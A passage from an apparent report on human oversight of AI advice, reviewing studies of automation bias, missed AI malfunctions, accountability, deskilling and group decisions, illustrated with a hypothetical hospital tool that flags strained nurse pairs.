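This small influence still changed who was chosen. Professionals without an AI tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. The paper says that the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the longer and more detailed report, more cautiously describes a weaker preference for women with either AI, and a reversal mainly among male professionals. The effect on nationality was clearer. The generic AI moved choices against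 Italian applicants, especially among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias without an AI.

The experiment also shows people overriding fair advice to suit their own preferences. The professionals had said beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and their choices reflected those preferences as strongly with an AI as without one. German professionals who used the fair AI still favoured Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine, rather than automation bias.

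That reluctance cost the professionals money. Lenders with the generic AI got back 110 points on average, and would have got back 120 if they had always followed it. Lenders with the fair AI got back 107, and would have got back 115 if they had always followed it. Lenders without any AI got back 109, no better than if they had picked applicants at random. These figures probably overstate how good the AIs' advice was, because the researchers had trained the AIs on the same applicants.

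Following the discriminatory AI would also have earned more than following the fair one, so the experiment gave professionals a financial reason to follow it. In later interviews, thirteen of the professionals generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. People can therefore defer to a biased system because their organisation rewards the result, even when they know about the bias.

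### A bias that no single case reveals

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied biases that nobody had pointed out. They asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. Each participant saw five CVs at a time and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one was plainly unqualified. Other participants had already judged the four qualified candidates to be about equally good. Choosing three of them therefore meant favouring either the white or the non-white pair.

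Participants made their first choice alone, then three more with recommendations that the researchers had written to look like an AI's. One set of recommendations was unbiased, one moderately biased and one completely biased. In the moderate version, the bias towards white candidates matched what the researchers had measured in three real language models. Other participants saw the same bias in reverse. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

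| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants who favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Completely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Completely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

When the bias was moderate, participants as a group reproduced it almost exactly. They resisted it only when it was complete, and then by only about 10 percentage points, or 14 to 15 for low-status jobs. Wilson told the University of Washington that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

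Since the candidates were equally qualified, though, a participant could use the recommendation to break a tie without choosing a worse candidate. The study is therefore weak evidence that people will follow bad advice when they can see that another candidate is better. It is stronger evidence about discrimination, which is easiest to hide when candidates are close. The data are also open to some doubt, since the researchers had to discard about a third of the choices, partly because some participants picked the unqualified candidate and partly because of an error in the recommendations.

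Each participant saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations, and nobody can detect a 74 per cent tilt from a single case. For high-status jobs, even participants who later called the recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. They may have formed that opinion after choosing, so this does not prove that they knowingly deferred to the AI. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop do not deal with this problem.

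A bias in the ward tool could be just as hard to see. Suppose 10 of the 30 nurses trained abroad, and the tool flags six nurses a month who may need help. If it flagged all nurses at the same rate, about two of the six would be from this group. If it flagged those trained abroad at twice the rate of their colleagues, about three would be. But even with equal rates, three or more would be flagged by chance in roughly three months out of ten, so the manager would have little reason to suspect bias. A director who pooled the flags from ten such wards would find about 30 of 60 where she expected 20, and could ask whether those nurses needed more help.

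The professionals in the European experiment hardly followed their AI's advice, whereas the Washington participants almost copied theirs. A likely reason is that the European applicants differed in education, income and interview score, so the professionals could form their own opinions. The professionals also had money at stake. A manager is probably easiest to influence when she has no opinion about a pair of nurses, which is also when she is least able to tell whether the tool is wrong.

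### Noticing that the advice has got worse

A tool that worked well when the hospital bought it can get worse, for example when the supplier updates it or the ward changes its shift pattern. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) tested whether people notice. In the trial, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI, and the researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally 0. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58. Only 12.5 per cent of them volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5 per cent said so when the researchers asked directly.

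If the AI was wrong every time in the last stage, the physicians could answer correctly only by rejecting its advice, so they rejected more than half of the bad advice. Yet most did not report that the system was failing. A person can disagree with a machine many times and attribute each disagreement to a hard case. A ward manager who does this protects the nurses in the cases she handles, but nobody repairs the tool.

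The trial is good evidence that people can miss a steep decline in an AI's performance, but its figures may not carry over to judgements about people. A heart sound has a correct classification, and the physician can listen to the recording. A manager has no recording of a working relationship and may never learn whether a flag was right, so she could do worse than the physicians. But she sees her nurses every day and may know things that the tool does not. The trial's AI also failed far more abruptly than most real systems do, and 38 per cent of the physicians were still in training.

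Other experiments confirm that when advice gets worse, people's decisions suffer before they adapt. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed a chess study in which the advice went from 80 per cent good to 20 per cent good after 20 of the 30 positions. The share of good moves people made fell from 70 per cent to 21 per cent over the next five positions, and recovered only to 33 per cent over the last five. The moves people picked before seeing the advice did not get worse, so the advice had caused the drop.

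Experience helps people catch bad advice, but even experienced people can be misled. In a study that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 per cent to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

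Dermatologists in another study Liu reanalysed were harder to mislead. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell only from 51 to 44 per cent. But when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice only about 10 per cent of the time. In a similar study of non-experts judging art, those who did best when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. A hospital that measures only how often its managers reject bad flags could therefore reward managers who ignore the tool.

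### Judging before seeing the advice

One popular remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they can rely on the AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and her colleagues tested three versions, in which people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. People using these versions accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion right away with an explanation, but they disliked the designs that helped most.

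Later results have been less encouraging. In the heart-sound trial, physicians who formed their own view first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first. In the last stage they got 52 per cent right, against 65 per cent for the other group. With only 48 physicians, that gap could well be due to chance, but it doesn't support asking people to form their own view first.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer science and logic questions, then discuss some of them with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the last discussion of one experiment, the model argued for the wrong answer to the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Of the students whose model had also been wrong in all four earlier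 discussions, 48 per cent gave up their correct answer. This shows that a person can commit to a correct answer and still abandon it minutes later. Because every student answered before the discussion, the experiment cannot show how much worse they would have done if they had not.

That figure is for students who did not learn the right answers along the way. Among students who did, only 21 per cent accepted the answer of a model that had been wrong each time. Feedback also had a drawback, because 67 per cent of those whose model had always been right accepted its first wrong answer. A ward manager gets little feedback of this kind, and a tool with a good record on staffing could make her less careful about its flags. She is better protected in another respect, because a tool that only raises flags can't try to persuade her through discussion. In the same experiment, the AI persuaded 17 per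 cent of students when it only stated its answer and 42 per cent when it could discuss the question.

It still makes sense for a manager to record her opinion first, because the hospital needs her judgement to be independent of the tool's in order to combine them. But the hospital should not expect this habit to protect her from bad advice.

### Explanations, training and warnings

The professionals in the European experiment followed the biased AI as often as the fair one, even though every grade came with an explanation that should have helped them catch the bias by clearly showing the AI's marks for gender and nationality.

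People do not always read an AI's explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) hid an attention check inside the explanation, and some participants missed it. Participants were right 65.5 per cent of the time before seeing the AI's suggestion and 72.3 per cent afterwards. Those who took less than two seconds over their final decision were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those who took more than 20 seconds. Hard cases may take longer, but people gained from the suggestion without studying the reasons for it. An explanation is more likely to help the manager if it points to something she can check, such as three particular shift swaps.

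Training has improved people's judgment of their own performance more than their decisions. In a study of logical reasoning that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial showed people how well they had done. Among those who had misjudged themselves, the average error in estimating their own score fell from 1.67 to 1.14. But the tutorial made no clear difference to their accuracy when the AI was wrong. The estimated change was a drop of 1.4 percentage points, and plausible effects ranged from a drop of 9 to a gain of 6.

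Wilson and colleagues tested something closer to workplace bias training. Before screening candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, which is common in such training and measures how quickly people connect racial groups with high or low status. They chose candidates who did not fit the usual stereotype for the job about 13 per cent more often than participants who took the test afterwards. The result is tentative. None of the detailed comparisons was statistically significant, and the experiment took only about 25 minutes, so a hospital could not count on the effect lasting until next month's roster.

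General warnings also look weak. Jones and colleagues told students that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically. The European researchers warned users of the generic AI about discrimination. People followed bad advice in both experiments, though neither included a group without the warning, so the warnings may have helped a little. A warning that "the tool can make mistakes" applies equally to all forty flags, so it does not help the manager choose which to check.

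### Accountability as a cause of vigilance

People may also check more carefully when they expect to have to justify themselves. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on whether such accountability reduces automation bias. Participants did a simulated flight task with a computer aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong directions. Participants who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. There was no comparable benefit for those accountable for a narrower part of the work, such as their speed.

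The earlier study of airline pilots was less encouraging. Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable the pilots were and found no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. This may only mean that careful pilots feel more accountable. The results suggest that telling professionals they are accountable is not enough if they do not come to feel accountable, or already do.

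The effect of accountability depends partly on what people have to justify. Process accountability requires people to explain how they reached a decision, while outcome accountability means they are judged by how it turned out. The manager would face process accountability if the panel asked what she had done to check the flag, and outcome accountability if it asked only whether the two nurses had clashed. In a 1999 review of the psychology of accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability leads to more careful thinking only under certain conditions. People must know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. That audience must be well informed and interested in both accuracy and how they reached their decision.

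People who know what their audience wants tend to supply it. The professionals who put their employer's interests first were accountable to people whose preferences they knew. A manager who knows that the director of nursing bought the tool and likes it may find it safest to follow every flag. Making the manager more accountable to that director could increase automation bias.

Outcomes are also a poor basis for judging the manager, because she can check a flag properly and still get a bad result. But process accountability, which judges her on how she checked, can become paperwork, for instance if she learns to type "discussed with staff" beside every flag. The panel would have to ask what she found out and what would have changed her mind.

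Recent evidence on how accountability affects work with automation is scarce. In a thesis at Arizona State University, Wilkins mentions one later experiment, from 2017, in which accountability also improved performance with automation. Wilkins still considers it unclear whether older findings on accountability apply to work with automated systems. None of the experiments involved advice about colleagues, so process accountability is reasonable to try on the ward but has not been tested for this purpose.

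### What long use does to skill

Every remedy assumes that overseers can judge cases without the machine, but they may lose that ability if they rarely use it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues of four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop, but the doctors were experienced and the change took only a few months.

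Judgements about information show a similar pattern. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they learned to tell true news from false with a chatbot's help. Participants were much more accurate while they had the chatbot. But from each session to the next, two weeks later, their accuracy on new items straight after using it fell by 7.7 percentage points, while their accuracy at the start of the session fell by 3.5 points. The researchers suspect that dependence on the chatbot or mental fatigue caused part of the steeper decline, and fatigue would not be a lasting loss of skill.

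How people use the AI appears to matter. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants solved problems with an AI and then without it. Those who said they had used the AI to get direct answers later solved the fewest problems and skipped the most. They also did worse than on a test before the experiment. Those who had used it in other ways did about as well as before or better. People who wanted quick answers may have been less motivated from the start, so the AI may not have caused the difference.

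None of these studies measured the ability to read a working relationship. A manager maintains that skill by talking to her nurses and watching handovers, and the tool could give her a reason to do less of both. She would then get less practice and have fewer conversations in which to learn things that the records do not contain.

### Where overseers did correct the system

Evidence from child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more hopeful. Call workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate, with help from a tool that scores each family's risk from 1 to 20. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied what happened when a technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some calls. They worked out the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.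 Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions in the same county. If the county had simply followed the tool, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, the workers described looking at a family's whole situation and making allowances for what the tool left out. A smaller gap does not prove that each decision was better, and the results on accuracy were mixed. But unlike the Washington participants, the workers did not reproduce the tool's disparity.

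The call workers were making real decisions with grave consequences, in a job they did every day. They could also compare the score with the caller's account and with the family's history, which they could look up themselves. The Washington participants had only four minutes with matched CVs, and the physicians had only the recording and the AI's answer. A ward manager who works alongside her nurses has more information than either group. But she cannot consider flags one at a time, as the call workers did with reports, when she has forty of them ten minutes before the shift changes.

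## What changes when several people share the decision?

A hospital could have an overloaded manager's deputy and a personnel officer help her review the flags. If the three divide forty flags in the ten minutes before the shift changes, each has about 45 seconds per flag instead of the 15 the manager had alone, but each flag still has only one reader. If all three read every flag, each still has only 15 seconds per flag, and the hospital is relying on one of them to notice what the others miss.

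Research on human–autonomy teams is less useful for this choice than its name suggests, because many of the teams it studies include only one person.

### How many people are in the team?

For *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers on human–AI teaming in full and recorded who the people were, what the AI did and who could see its output. In 27 papers one person worked with an AI, and in 23 several people worked together as peers. The others dealt with workplaces, clinics and similar settings, reviewed earlier research, or described the people too vaguely to classify. Based on their titles and abstracts, 74 of the papers had looked like direct evidence about people working with AI, but 36 of those no longer qualified after a full reading, for example because they proposed a design without observing anyone use it.

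About half of the one-person studies described their results in terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination", so a paper's vocabulary was a poor guide to whether it studied a group. In one of these studies, endoscopists each reviewed videos of lesions with an AI's help. In another paper from the audit, teams of four doctors and nurses worked with an AI agent in a simulated intensive-care unit. Only the intensive-care study can show how clinicians work with each other.

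Shi and colleagues chose the papers to cover varied settings, so their counts don't show how common each kind of study is. Classifying the papers also took much judgement. When two coders independently recorded who had worked with whom, they agreed in only 16 of 31 comparisons, and a lead researcher then decided the final labels.

Hughes and Habli coded 54 experiments, and most of the set-ups in them (34 of 58) also paired one human with one AI. They sorted the experiments by how the members depended on each other, whether their roles were interchangeable, who led and how information flowed. Five combinations of these features cover 42 of the experiments.

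| Type of team | Members | How they work | Who leads | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One human, one AI | The AI does its part, then the human decides | The human | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | All interact at once, in different roles | Shared | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One human, one AI | They go back and forth, usually because each has something the other lacks | One member throughout | 6 |
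| Paired equanimity | One human, one AI | They go back and forth, doing the same job | Shared | 4 |
| Group equanimity | Three or more | All interact at once, doing the same job | Shared | 3 |

Only eight of these 42 experiments mainly involved several humans, because many of the larger teams had one person and several AIs. A ward committee that discusses the tool's flags but leaves the decision to the manager fits none of the five types, since the larger teams all shared leadership. Hughes and Habli calculate that 25 of the 54 experiments would be excluded if an AI had to be more than a tool and have its own role to count as a team member.

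### Five routes from advice to outcome

The same advice can affect a group differently depending on who sees it, who controls it and who answers for the result. Shi and colleagues describe five routes from an AI's role to an outcome, and a single ward tool could take any of them:

- *Advisory calibration.* The tool sends a flag to the manager alone, and she learns when to trust it. Studies of this route can show whether one person decides better.
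- *Shared coordination.* The whole committee sees the flag, and its members respond to it and to each other. Here a study can show whether the group coordinates or decides better.
- *Task orchestration.* The tool assigns each flag to a committee member to check, which may change workload and efficiency.
- *Collective facilitation.* The tool drafts several rosters, and the members select from them, revise them and combine them. The outcome is the group's creativity, learning or performance.
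- *Supervisory accountability.* A record of the flags and the manager's responses goes to the director of nursing, who can question her about it.

Evidence about one route may not apply to another. For example, a trial in which managers made better decisions with private flags would not show that a committee would discuss the flags well. Shi and colleagues derived the routes by interpreting the papers, and they don't claim that the list is complete or establishes causes.

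### Groups and individuals with the same advice

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) offers the most direct comparison of individuals and groups. Online workers predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, they saw a short profile and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used. After practising with feedback, 93 people judged six defendants alone. Ninety-two groups of two or three strangers discussed six defendants in a chatroom and had to agree on each answer.

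| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Made the correct decision | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Followed the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out because COMPAS was right about only 57 per cent of the defendants. The same habit would help with a more accurate AI. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time and people followed it at the rates in the table, groups would be right in about 72 per cent of cases and individuals in 61. On the ward the habit could do harm, because fewer than half of the flagged pairs in the example with 435 pairs of nurses were really strained.

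Groups were more even than individuals in their accuracy across races, but not in how often they predicted reoffending. Individuals judged 48 per cent of the Black defendants correctly, 14 percentage points below their accuracy on white defendants. For groups, the gap was less than 2 points. Both groups and individuals predicted reoffending 8 or 9 points more often for Black defendants than for white defendants, although equal shares of each had reoffended.

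Anonymous strangers in a chatroom are a weak model of colleagues with years of shared work. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on an algorithm for child-protection teams, has more encouraging results and suggests that deciding in teams may have contributed to the tool's success. But the researchers could not compare teams with individuals directly and could rely only on daily changes in team size.

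### A second crew member

Aviation has long relied on a second person to catch the first person's mistakes. Linda Skitka's report to NASA describes an experiment, later published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000), that tested whether this also works against automation bias. Forty-eight students did a simulated flight task alone and 96 did it in pairs. A computer aid announced events that needed a response, but missed six and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges and map were always right. In the pairs, the pilot worked the controls and both members were responsible for monitoring, though the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve.

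On average, students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either figure. If two people had each missed 31 per cent of the events independently, and either could have raised the alarm, both would have missed only about 10 per cent, or 0.6 of the six. Having to do sums may partly explain why the co-pilot didn't help more, but real co-pilots and deputy ward managers also have other work to do.

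Training about automation errors helped more than working with a partner did. Students who learned beforehand about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not reliably help, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one. None of these measures reduced the number of missed events. A parallel study also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

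### Why extra people can add so little

One explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person does less because somebody else is also responsible. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. People can leave responsibility to a machine in the same way. In another of Skitka's experiments, students who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44) and follow more wrong instructions (0.66). On a committee that uses a tool, a member can assume that a colleague or the software has checked the flag.

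The reoffending experiment gives mixed evidence on diffusion of responsibility. Participants used a pie chart to divide credit for their correct decisions and responsibility for their wrong ones. Chiang and colleagues compared each slice with an equal share, and by this measure group members blamed the AI for wrong decisions no more than individuals did. But an equal share is half for one person with an AI, and only a third once teammates are on the chart. Individuals gave themselves about 55 per cent of the credit for correct decisions, while group members gave themselves about 34 per cent. A person's own share can therefore shrink a great deal without anyone shifting blame to the AI.

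Advice can also become the group's common starting point. Many of the chatroom discussions opened with the AI's prediction, and some covered only whether it was reasonable. Participants also used the prediction to settle disagreements. One wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The experiment's design encouraged both habits. A "risk analysis bot" posted the prediction as the first message in every chat, and the groups had to reach a consensus, whereas a committee whose chair can decide has less need for a machine to break ties.

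Conformity is a further risk, and both human majorities and AIs can produce it. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same unpopular answer. Others heard that answer from a synthetic voice they believed was an AI, which gave either no reasons or a sentence or two of them. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, the averages were 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none.

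The index does not show how many answers people changed, and participants in the AI conditions faced no human majority. In a committee, pressure from the AI and pressure from colleagues could add up. A flag with a plausible explanation might persuade the personnel officer, whose agreement would then make it harder for the deputy to object.

The deputy may stay silent anyway if the manager writes her appraisal. Lower-ranking members often go along with a majority in public while disagreeing in private, so the group doesn't hear what they know. This matters on the ward because the most junior person in the room may be the one who works beside the nurses.

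### Private advice and advice shown to all

Only 20 of the 86 papers that Shi and colleagues read specified who could see the AI's output. Another 45 made clear that people could see or notice the AI, but not which people. Researchers therefore have little evidence for choosing between giving advice privately and sharing it with the group.

Suppose that three committee members and an AI tool each judge a pair of nurses correctly 70 per cent of the time. If the members judge independently and vote, the majority is right in 78 per cent of cases. Now suppose that each member sees the tool's answer first, adopts it half the time and judges independently the other half. Each member is still right 70 per cent of the time, but the majority is right in only 74 per cent of cases. When the tool is wrong, the majority is right in only 28 per cent of cases, whereas it would be right in 78 per cent if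 the members judged independently.

Sending the flag to the manager alone keeps the others' judgments independent, but her colleagues can't challenge a flag they haven't seen, and she can present the tool's view as her own. Sharing the advice gives everyone the same material to question and can help members learn who has first-hand knowledge of which nurses. It also spreads an unverified claim about two nurses to more of their colleagues. The reader's rank matters too, because a record that helps peers keep track of each other's work can become a means of surveillance when a superior reads it, as Shi and colleagues point out.

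The hospital could get some of both benefits by showing the flag to all three members only after each has written down a judgement. This may protect committee members from bad advice no better than it protects individuals, but it would reveal disagreement that a discussion might have hidden.

### An AI that argues the other side

Groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the majority. The role can seem insincere, and the person who takes it can lose some goodwill, so researchers have tried giving the job to an AI.

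In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 groups of four. Each group chose an employee to promote and a company to sign a contract with. The researchers gave three "seniors" in each group instructions that favoured stability and one "junior" instructions that favoured ambition. They told participants that the seniors would decide whether the junior earned a bonus, though everyone eventually received the same pay. Each group did one task on its own and the other with a language model, which challenged the emerging consensus in the chat after about every eight messages.

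On seven-point scales, average satisfaction with the decision process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 with the AI, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Juniors' satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96, a larger increase than seniors'. The researchers' main concern was psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished or excluded. Among juniors it rose from 3.67 to 4.08, which could be due to chance, and it stayed far below the seniors' level of about 6. Workload did not change significantly either. With only 12 juniors, the experiment could have missed a real benefit or harm.

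The interviews were mixed too. One junior was relieved that "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion", but another thought the AI was a waste of energy if the outcome stayed the same. One senior found it useful at first but later ignored it. The experiment did not measure whether the groups made better decisions, and people may be more satisfied with a poor decision because they feel they have tested it.

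*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that passes on a real objection. A junior member sends the AI a private message, and the AI rewords it and presents it to the group as its own view. If nobody sends a message, the AI makes up a counterargument, so an objection from the AI does not by itself reveal that a member disagrees. The paper reports no test of this design. The researchers warn that amplifying an opinion nobody has checked could introduce new bias.

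Disguising the source also weakens the evidence. If the deputy says that one of the nurses has started an evening course, the manager can ask how she knows. But an AI's remark that the two nurses "may have other reasons" for not swapping shifts sounds like speculation, and nobody can follow it up.

A ward committee would already have one AI's advice, so it may need an objector that argues against the AI's flag rather than the majority's view. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues examined a devil's advocate in groups with AI advice. Lee and colleagues cite that work when they complain that current agents cannot fully follow a live discussion, so they tend to interrupt late or at the wrong moment. An AI that objects to everything would also argue against correct flags as well as wrong ones. This is a risk because students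 in experiments by Jones and colleagues often gave up correct answers when a language model argued against them. An AI objector is worth a trial on the ward, but the hospital should judge it by the committee's decisions, not by how much its members liked the meeting.

### When a committee hides who decided

A committee can make a decision more accountable because its members have to give reasons to each other. A manager who wants to dismiss a flag about a nurse she likes must explain why to two colleagues. If they have written down their opinions privately, she doesn't know what they want to hear. Lerner and Tetlock found that this is one of the conditions under which accountability makes people think more carefully.

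A committee can also involve so many people in a decision that nobody outside can tell who should answer for it. Hughes and Habli use an older phrase for this, the "problem of many hands". The groups that agreed to "go with the machine" are a small example, because every member consented without being persuaded and the AI that settled the matter could not be held to account.

Logging the tool's output does not solve this. Shi and colleagues argue that a record creates accountability only if it reaches somebody who can question, correct or penalise the decision. It must also be clear who had control. On the ward, a grievance panel should therefore be able to see what each decision-maker thought before the flag appeared, what changed their minds and who made the final choice.

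Members should write down their reasons when they make the decision, because even professionals misremember. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" cues they would have expected but that had not been present. Months later, a committee member could sincerely remember seeing two nurses avoid each other when it hadn't happened.

The minutes should also reflect how the committee actually decides. If the manager decides after hearing the others, the minutes should name her as the decider and record any objections. If all three members vote, the minutes should record each vote and the reason for it. A nurse who lost her night shifts cannot tell whom to ask for an explanation if the entry reads "the committee accepted the tool's recommendation."

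## What can an AI soundly advise about the members of a group?

Adding reviewers helps little if the flags they review are usually wrong. The ward tool tries to estimate how people get on with each other, which is harder than estimating something about one person. Researchers have tested few tools of this kind in a real trial.

### Why groups are harder than individuals

A group of *n* people contains *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 8 people form 28 pairs and the ward's 30 nurses form 435. A nurse may enjoy working with a colleague who finds her exhausting, so each pair needs two estimates. A tool that predicts how each nurse regards each of the others therefore makes 870 estimates, compared with 30 for a tool that rates each nurse individually.

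A tool can't rate a group by adding up its members' intelligence. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) reviews research in which a group's performance across many tasks was not strongly linked to the average or highest intelligence of its members. Groups did better when members were sensitive to one another and shared the talking evenly. Mixing people of different backgrounds or outlooks helped some groups and caused conflict in others, and researchers don't agree on which differences help.

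An AI that advises about a group has few comparable groups to learn from. NASA runs simulated space missions in a sealed habitat in Houston, in campaigns of four 45-day missions. Between campaigns it may change the tasks, the habitat or the sources of stress, so *When people start getting real*, a study of how crews live together, analyses each campaign separately. Hospitals present the same problem, because their wards differ and their staff keep changing.

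Advice also changes the group it describes. If the manager separates two nurses because the tool flagged strain between them, they will share no shifts next month. If the tool treats shared shifts as a sign of a good relationship, it will then count the separation as new evidence of strain.

These difficulties affect some uses more than others.

| Use | What goes in | What the tool predicts or produces | Who acts |
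|---|---|---|---|
| Composing teams | Skills, personality, past work together | Which people will work well together | A manager, teacher or mission planner, or the members |
| Monitoring a group | Positions, speech, surveys | Whether cohesion or communication is changing | A manager, or the group itself |
| Flagging individuals | Personal records, questionnaires | Who is in difficulty or soon will be | A manager or counsellor |
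| Facilitating discussion | What members say or write | Summaries, questions, draft statements | The group |

### Composing teams

Software can easily produce balanced teams, but balance matters only if it helps them do good work. *TeamUp* (2026) describes a program that gave 83 per cent of simulated students a project close to their level of experience, compared with 34 per cent under random allocation. Simulated students can't show whether such teams learn more. *An artificial intelligence tool for heterogeneous team formation in the classroom* (2016) reports a trial with real students, which used a theory about the roles people play in teams. By the third activity more students saw a positive attitude in their teammates, but performance did not clearly improve.

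*Shaping Collaborations with Algorithms* (Gomez-Zara, Kam and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of putting 332 people into 83 teams. An algorithm assigned some people at random and assigned others to make each team varied. The rest chose their teammates from a ranked list of suggestions. For some of them, the algorithm covertly moved people who would add variety higher up the list. Each team spent 30 minutes designing recruitment materials, which student judges rated for creativity on a five-point scale.

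Teams chosen from the adjusted list scored 0.45 points higher than those chosen from the ordinary list. No other two conditions differed significantly in score, so no method clearly beat random assignment. The varied teams that the algorithm assigned also talked less than the random teams. On average, about 0.5 fewer teammates named each member as a frequent contact. It is unclear why the adjusted list worked, because the teams it produced were not significantly more varied than the freely chosen ones.

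Research for NASA has tried to predict working relationships. Noshir Contractor, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight, in *Houston, We Have a Solution*, that the agency wanted a kind of weather forecast for teams. Antone (2020) describes the resulting model, which uses the personalities, schedules and earlier reports about one another of a four-person crew to simulate how each member will come to regard the others. The researchers had data from eight crews in the Houston habitat, and tested the model's predictions for each crew after fitting it to the other seven.

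They scored the predictions with a measure called F1. If *P* is the share of predicted relationships that really existed and *R* is the share of real relationships that the model predicted, then

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

The model scored 0.81 for predicting whom crew members would enjoy working with, but only 0.37 for predicting who would make tasks difficult. Antone attributes the gap partly to how rarely crew members named a crewmate as making tasks difficult. They did so only 23.3 per cent of the time, whereas they enjoyed working with a given crewmate 81.3 per cent of the time.

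Measured by F1, the model did no better on a new crew than rules that ignore who is in it. Predicting that everyone would enjoy working with everyone gives *P* = 0.813 and *R* = 1, for an F1 of about 0.90. Predicting that everyone would find everyone difficult gives an F1 of about 0.38.

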